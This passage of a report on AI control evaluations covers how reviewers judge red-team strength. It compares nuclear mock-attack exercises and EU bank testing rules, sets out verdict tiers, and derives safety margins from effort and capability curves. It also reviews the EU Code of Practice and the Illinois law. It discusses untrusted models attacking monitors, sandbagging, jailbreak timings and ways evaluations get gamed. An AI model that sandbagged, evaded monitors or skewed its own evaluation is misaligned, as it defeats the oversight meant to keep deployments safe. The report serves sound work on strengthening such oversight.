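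The figure may overstate how many findings companies ignore. A response counted only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so an unannounced repair would look the same as no repair. Companies have some reason to keep repairs to safeguards quiet. But outsiders can't credit a developer for repairs they can't see, and reviewers need to know whether a flaw was repaired to judge whether later red teams will face it.

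Casper and colleagues found that only 40 of the 211 hazards had led to any documented policy response, and only one of those 40 led to binding action. They recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up like those in other industries. A contract with outside attackers could do this on a small scale by setting a deadline for the developer's written reply to each finding and paying the attackers to return and retest the repairs.

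### Mock attackers at American nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry has staged mock attacks on its own sites for decades, and has made several mistakes that AI developers could repeat. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the exercises at commercial nuclear power plants. Some plants had used more guards than on a normal day, and had faced attackers who were untrained in terrorist tactics and carried rubber guns.

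In 2004 the industry's trade association chose Wackenhut, a security company, to supply better-trained attackers for the exercises, but Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants. The GAO told Congress that this raised questions about the attackers' independence. Whenever Wackenhut's attackers won at one of those plants, they embarrassed the company's own guards and put its larger guarding contract at risk.

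The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the plants, kept control of how the exercises were designed and scored. In 2005 Congress ordered it to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results. The same law required mock attacks at least every three years and an annual report to Congress, in classified and unclassified versions, on the results and any corrective action.

Even when officials score a test, its results are unreliable if the defenders know the attack plan in advance. In June 2003 the Energy Department tested the guard force at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee where Wackenhut also supplied the guards. The guards did suspiciously well, and in January 2004 the department's inspector general reported that two of them had seen computer simulations of all four attack scenarios shortly before the test. The inspector general judged the results tainted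 and unreliable.

People who had worked at the site also described tricks going back to the 1980s. Guards had learned in advance which building and wall the attackers would target. Supervisors had swapped in their best people for the day and parked trucks where they would make good barricades. Some guards had disabled the laser equipment that registered when they had been "shot".

Each trick has a counterpart in a control evaluation. A developer could put its best human reviewers on duty, make the monitor more sensitive for a week, or add a rule aimed at the test tasks. Interfering with the laser equipment corresponds to adjusting the scoring. This can happen without a conspiracy, because a manager who hears that outsiders are coming will naturally want everyone to be at their best. The outside reviewer should compare staffing, settings and alarm rates during the test with those from the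 month before.

### How Europe's banks choose their attackers

European financial law has rules on when a company may attack itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms, and Article 26 requires the more important ones to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. In these tests, skilled attackers target the firm's live systems as a real adversary would. The firm proposes which critical functions to include, and the authorities must validate the choice.

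DORA lets some firms use their own staff as attackers, but they must use outsiders for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outsiders every time. Under Article 27, the authority must approve a firm's use of in-house testers and verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test. The firm must also use an outside provider of threat intelligence, which works out who might attack and how.

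External testers also have to meet standards. They need proven expertise, certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct, independent assurance that they manage the risks of testing soundly, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. AI has no comparable standards for people who attack control measures, and a strict certification rule today would probably exclude some of the best attackers. It would already be reasonable to require insurance and an independent check of the attackers' own security.

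Technical rules that the EU adopted in 2025 require a small control team inside the firm to manage the test without telling the defenders about it. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, three times as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice for AI.

DORA's testing schedule would be too slow for AI, because developers replace their models every few months. On the basic three-year cycle, a firm that used its own staff whenever the rules allowed would face outside attackers only once in nine years. It makes more sense to count tests than years. Outsiders could carry out at least one control evaluation in three, and every evaluation for the deployments where a failure would do the most harm.

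### Rules worth copying

The nuclear and banking cases both suggest that the developer shouldn't choose its attackers alone. OpenAI can approve or reject the individual Transluce staff who will work there, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out the person most likely to embarrass it. It would be better for the reviewer to choose the attackers from a list the developer has already screened, and for the developer to give written reasons for every name it removes.

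The developer can still pay for the work by putting a fixed sum into an account that the reviewer controls before the work starts. The sum should be fixed because a bonus for finding flaws would encourage exaggerated reports. The hope of a repeat contract encourages mild reports, so outside attackers shouldn't depend on one developer for most of their income. Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 but still worried about its relationships with companies, because it needs their permission to do its work. Guaranteed access for a second visit, whatever the first one finds, may protect an evaluator as much as guaranteed pay.

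Wackenhut's position shows the risk of using firms that sell both attack and defence, so a company that supplies a developer's monitor shouldn't also supply the people who test it. Apollo Research markets a monitoring product called Watcher and would face this conflict if a developer asked it to attack safeguards that included Watcher. Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but a reviewer shouldn't count it as an independent check.

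Only the attackers, the reviewer and a control team of two or three people at the developer should know the plan of attack. At Y-12, a whole exercise was spoiled because two people had seen the scenarios in advance. The control team needs enough authority to stop a test that is about to damage something real, and its members should have no part in building or running the safeguards. The team should also keep a dated list of everyone who learns about the test.

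A developer that has to use its own attackers can still copy DORA's rule about threat intelligence by having an outside group decide which harms the simulated model should aim for, what it would know, and which kinds of attack the team must try. The in-house team would contribute its knowledge of the systems but wouldn't decide how dangerous the simulated model is. This would suit a small developer that can't host outsiders for months.

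The banking rules are less helpful on publication. A bank sends a summary of the findings and its repair plans to the authority, which certifies that the test met the requirements, and the public may see none of it. An AI developer often has no authority to report to, so the reviewer needs the right to publish. The nuclear model fits better, with the evaluator writing two versions of the report. The full version, with working attacks, would go to the developer's board and to a government institute. The public version would give the rates, the effort, the limits on access and the state of repairs.

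## Turning the findings into a verdict

After the checks, the reviewer has several attack rates, a detection rate for planted weaknesses and a training record. Whoever approves the deployment needs to know from this evidence whether the red team's measured rate plus any margin, r(red) + m, is at least as high as the rate for the model's own best attack.

The verdict should be no stronger than the weakest check supports. The reviewer shouldn't average the results, because a thorough search doesn't make up for a model that performed below its ability.

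Corrections to the figure can overlap. If a better scaffold doubles the success rate and fine-tuning also doubles it, the two together might double or quadruple it. The reviewer should rerun the best attack with both changes and use the measured result.

### Five verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The red team's strength cannot be judged | Missing records, or no way for outsiders to test anything | Nothing about the safeguards |
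| The developer's figure is too low | One repeatable attack, within the model's abilities, that clearly beats r(red) + m | The claimed bound is false, and the safeguards fail if the attack also beats the limit |
| The figure is a minimum | Good records and a rescored result, but a missing check or a success rate that is still rising | The real rate is probably at least this high |
| The bound held against the attackers tested | Full elicitation, witnessed training against sandbagging, a good detection rate, and held-out attacks and outside attackers that didn't beat the final figure | Several capable groups failed to find a better attack |
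| The bound holds for this model, these safeguards and this period | All of the above, a margin with its own argument, and a list of conditions that end the verdict | The developer can treat the risk as below the limit until one of those conditions occurs |

A developer might withhold its records to get a verdict of "cannot be judged" instead of "too low". To remove that incentive, the reviewer should list what the developer refused to share, and whoever decides on deployment should treat both verdicts as failing to support it.

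The safeguards can still be adequate when the developer's figure is too low. If the developer claims 1% and an outsider reaches 3%, the claim is wrong, but the rate is still under a 5% limit. The reviewer should also doubt the 3%, since the red team has already missed one better attack.

### Setting the margin

The safety margin covers attackers stronger than the red team, such as the same model with more time or a better idea. It doesn't cover chance error in the measured attack success rate, so the reviewer should first replace that rate with the upper end of its confidence interval. This matters most when no attack succeeded, because multiplying zero by any margin still gives zero. If 0 of 100 attempts succeeded, the 95% interval runs up to 3.6%.

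#### From effort

In a control evaluation, evaluators usually fix the red team's effort and measure its success rate. They can also fix the success rate and measure how much effort the red team needs to reach it, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does for safeguards against misuse. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

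The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but two systems are too few to support a claim about generations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". His team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse but only 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a different pair of systems could have given a very different factor.

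The 10 minutes also covered finding and exploiting a publicly known weakness, while the 7 hours included developing a new attack. If someone published that attack before the company fixed the weakness it exploits, others might also be able to break the second system in minutes.

Newer figures don't settle whether the trend has continued. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, but that is a different kind of request. In February, UK AISI announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may soon be a poor measure of difficulty.

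To turn effort into a margin, the reviewer needs to know how fast success rises with it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, cite earlier work in which jailbreak success followed a power law in the number of attempts. If low attack rates in a control evaluation follow a similar pattern, then

rate at effort E = r(red) × (E / E_red)ᵇ

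E_red is the effort the red team spent, and b describes how fast the rate grows with effort. If each doubling of effort multiplies the rate by 1.25, b is about 0.32. Ten times the effort then multiplies the rate by about 2.1. A rate of 1.5% would become 3.1%, so the margin would be 1.6 percentage points.

Measuring b is hard when attacks rarely work. At a success rate of 0.5%, 600 attempts produce about three successes, too few to draw a curve. The team can measure the growth on a deliberately weakened copy of the safeguards, where attacks succeed more often, but then has to assume the growth is the same on the real ones.

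#### From the attacker's capability

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, after training the attackers not to refuse. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve:

log-odds of success = a + b × capability gap

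The capability gap is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and a and b are constants fitted to each target. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

In a control evaluation, the untrusted model is the attacker and the monitor is the closest equivalent to a target. A developer could run the same attacks with three successive models against the same safeguards. If the attacks succeed 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the time, the success rate is doubling with each model and would reach about 4% with the next one if the trend continued.

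The defender's capability is a much less reliable guide. Four early versions of Meta's Llama model resisted attacks far better than the curve predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can outweigh capability. AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. It attributes strong safeguards mostly to the work companies put into them. A reviewer should therefore draw a separate curve for each set of safeguards.

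Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as the models they attack improve. If a human red team succeeds less often against each new monitor, the safeguards may be improving against people but not against the untrusted model.

#### By judgement

Developers often have no usable curve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do and calls for "appropriate safety margins", but gives no numbers. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin without giving its size. It lists uncertainties the margin should cover, including poor elicitation, safeguards that a model or person gets around, and the accuracy of past similar assessments.

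Past accuracy is the easiest of these to turn into a number. Suppose outsiders checked five of a developer's earlier evaluations and raised the rates by factors of 1.5, 2, 2, 3 and 6. A conservative reviewer would multiply the new rate by 6 rather than by the average of 2.9. The reviewer should choose the rule before seeing the new result, because someone who has seen it can easily find reasons for a margin that produces a pass.

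### The limits of extrapolation

Both kinds of curve rely on the assumption that a stronger attacker will be a somewhat better version of the ones already tested. A new idea can break that pattern. Griffin and colleagues found no way past one monitor for several weeks, then found three separate ones. Their attacks raised its miss rate from 0.5% to over 20%.

A reviewer who had drawn an effort curve during those weeks would have seen a flat line and added almost no margin. Even multiplying the 0.5% by six would have given only 3%. The capability curve has a similar weakness, because the bottom of an S-shaped curve is nearly flat and a reviewer may not be able to tell from weak attackers' results where the steep part begins. A margin can cover modest improvements on known attacks, but the developer needs a stronger red team to guard against a much better attack.

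A margin large enough for such surprises would be much harder to meet. With a 40-fold margin, a limit of 5% would require a rate below 0.125%. Showing this would take about 2,950 attempts without a success, compared with 72 for a rate below 5%. The developer might also have to add human reviewers, accept more false alarms, or give up useful work that the model could have done safely. If no red team could satisfy the margin, developers would have little reason to pay for a better one. The margin should therefore shrink as the evidence for the red team's strength improves.

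### One case from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to work inside its network. The developer reports that attacks succeed 1% of the time, below the limit of 5%, and adds no margin.

| Check | Result | Reviewer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | 4 of 400 runs succeeded | 1% |
| Records | Refusals and broken tests had spoiled 100 runs, leaving 4 successes in 300 | 1.3% |
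| Elicitation | With the token budget of the deployed agent, 8 of 400 succeed | 2% |
| Sandbagging | After training in front of a witness, 12 of 400 succeed | 3% |
| Planted weaknesses | The red team finds 5 of 10 severe flaws | 3% |
| Held-out attacks | In the best family, 14 of 100 fresh examples succeed | 14% |

The reviewer cannot judge the red team's strength until the records arrive, and can then call the developer's 1% a minimum. The rise to 2% could be chance, but the 3% has a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.2%, so the developer's figure is too low. An honest comparison model gains about as much from the same training, so the reviewer does not claim that the untrusted model was sandbagging, but still uses the 3%. That rate is under the limit, though the interval leaves no room for a margin.

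The red team found only half of the planted weaknesses, so a better attack may well exist, but the reviewer can't tell from this how good it is. Doubling the 3% to 6% to allow for missed attacks would be a mistake, because a missed attack could succeed 1% of the time or 50%.

For one of the held-out attacks, the interval for the success rate runs from about 8% to 22%, so even the low end is above the limit. The untrusted model also carried out this attack itself. The safeguards therefore fail, and the reviewer doesn't need to pay outside attackers to confirm it.

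The developer repairs the safeguards, adds outsiders to its red team and asks for a new review. This time the model has its full budget and the same training from the start. The best attack succeeds in 3 of 600 runs, or 0.5%, with an interval reaching 1.5%. New held-out attacks do no better, nor does a separate group of outside attackers. The enlarged red team finds 9 of 10 new planted weaknesses. The bound has now held against the attackers tested.

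The margin determines whether the developer gets the strongest verdict. If the margin assumes the model could spend ten times the red team's effort, the effort curve from the earlier example raises 1.5% to 3.1%, and the developer passes. It fails if the margin is based on the error in its last figure, which was too low by a factor of 14, because 14 times 0.5% is 7%.

The developer could fairly object that the old record comes from a weaker team. But each round had only ten planted weaknesses, so the improvement from five finds to nine might be partly luck. The reviewer should keep the verdict at "held against the attackers tested" and say what would change it, such as a campaign by another outside team that also gets no further than 0.5%. In the meantime, the developer could use the agent only on code where a backdoor would do little damage.

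### When the verdict expires

Each of these verdicts applies only to one model and one set of safeguards, and both change quickly. The reviewer should write down what would invalidate the verdict and which checks the developer would then have to repeat.

A new untrusted model requires nearly all of them, because it may be better at attacking, better at holding back or harder to watch. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest mock network AISI had built for testing hacking skills. On the same day, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. A monitor that worked well on last year's model may therefore miss more of what this year's model does.

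If only the safeguards change, the developer can usually keep the results on sandbagging, but it has to rerun the best attacks and add held-out ones. Better elicitation strengthens the attacker while the safeguards stay the same. Joshua Clymer's post for Redwood Research recommends repeating evaluations at intervals because scaffolds and training methods improve gradually.

For a published attack, the reviewer may only need to quickly test it and close variations. If the attack works, that settles the verdict. If it fails, the reviewer should still check whether the red team had thought of it.

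The *Code of Practice* offers a sensible default for the remaining cases. Developers that sign it have to update their report on a model when something materially undermines their argument that the risk is acceptable, including a serious incident or near miss with a similar model. They also generally have to send an update at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Six months is a reasonable limit on how long to rely on a control verdict, though a new model will often make the verdict outdated sooner.

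### What the law requires

The *Code of Practice* comes closer to addressing red-team strength than the Illinois law does. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

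The *Code of Practice* requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and to test safeguards under adversarial pressure. Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power and, where appropriate, a helpful-only version of the model. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A developer that relies on the failed search must allow for the extra uncertainty.

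These rules cover many causes of a weak red team, but they don't require anyone to measure how much the team misses. For elicitation, the minimum is to match the people who might misuse the model and the way developers expect to use it. That mostly means matching human attackers, which is easier than matching the model's own best attack, as a control evaluation must.

The exemption for similar models is also risky. It depends partly on benchmark scores, and a model could score no higher than its predecessor but be better at getting past a particular monitor. A reviewer should ask for at least a short new campaign before extending a verdict to a similar model.

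The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need and publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days of receiving it.

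But the audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and those rules set no standard for a red team. A developer has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess its safeguards and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. A developer that describes a weak process and follows it can still pass the audit.

The same section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor might question a published 1% if the developer's own records showed that the red team was weak. Developers must also comply with the frameworks they write. If a developer promised in its framework to use planted weaknesses, held-out attacks and outside attackers in every control evaluation, the auditor would have to check each year whether it had done so.
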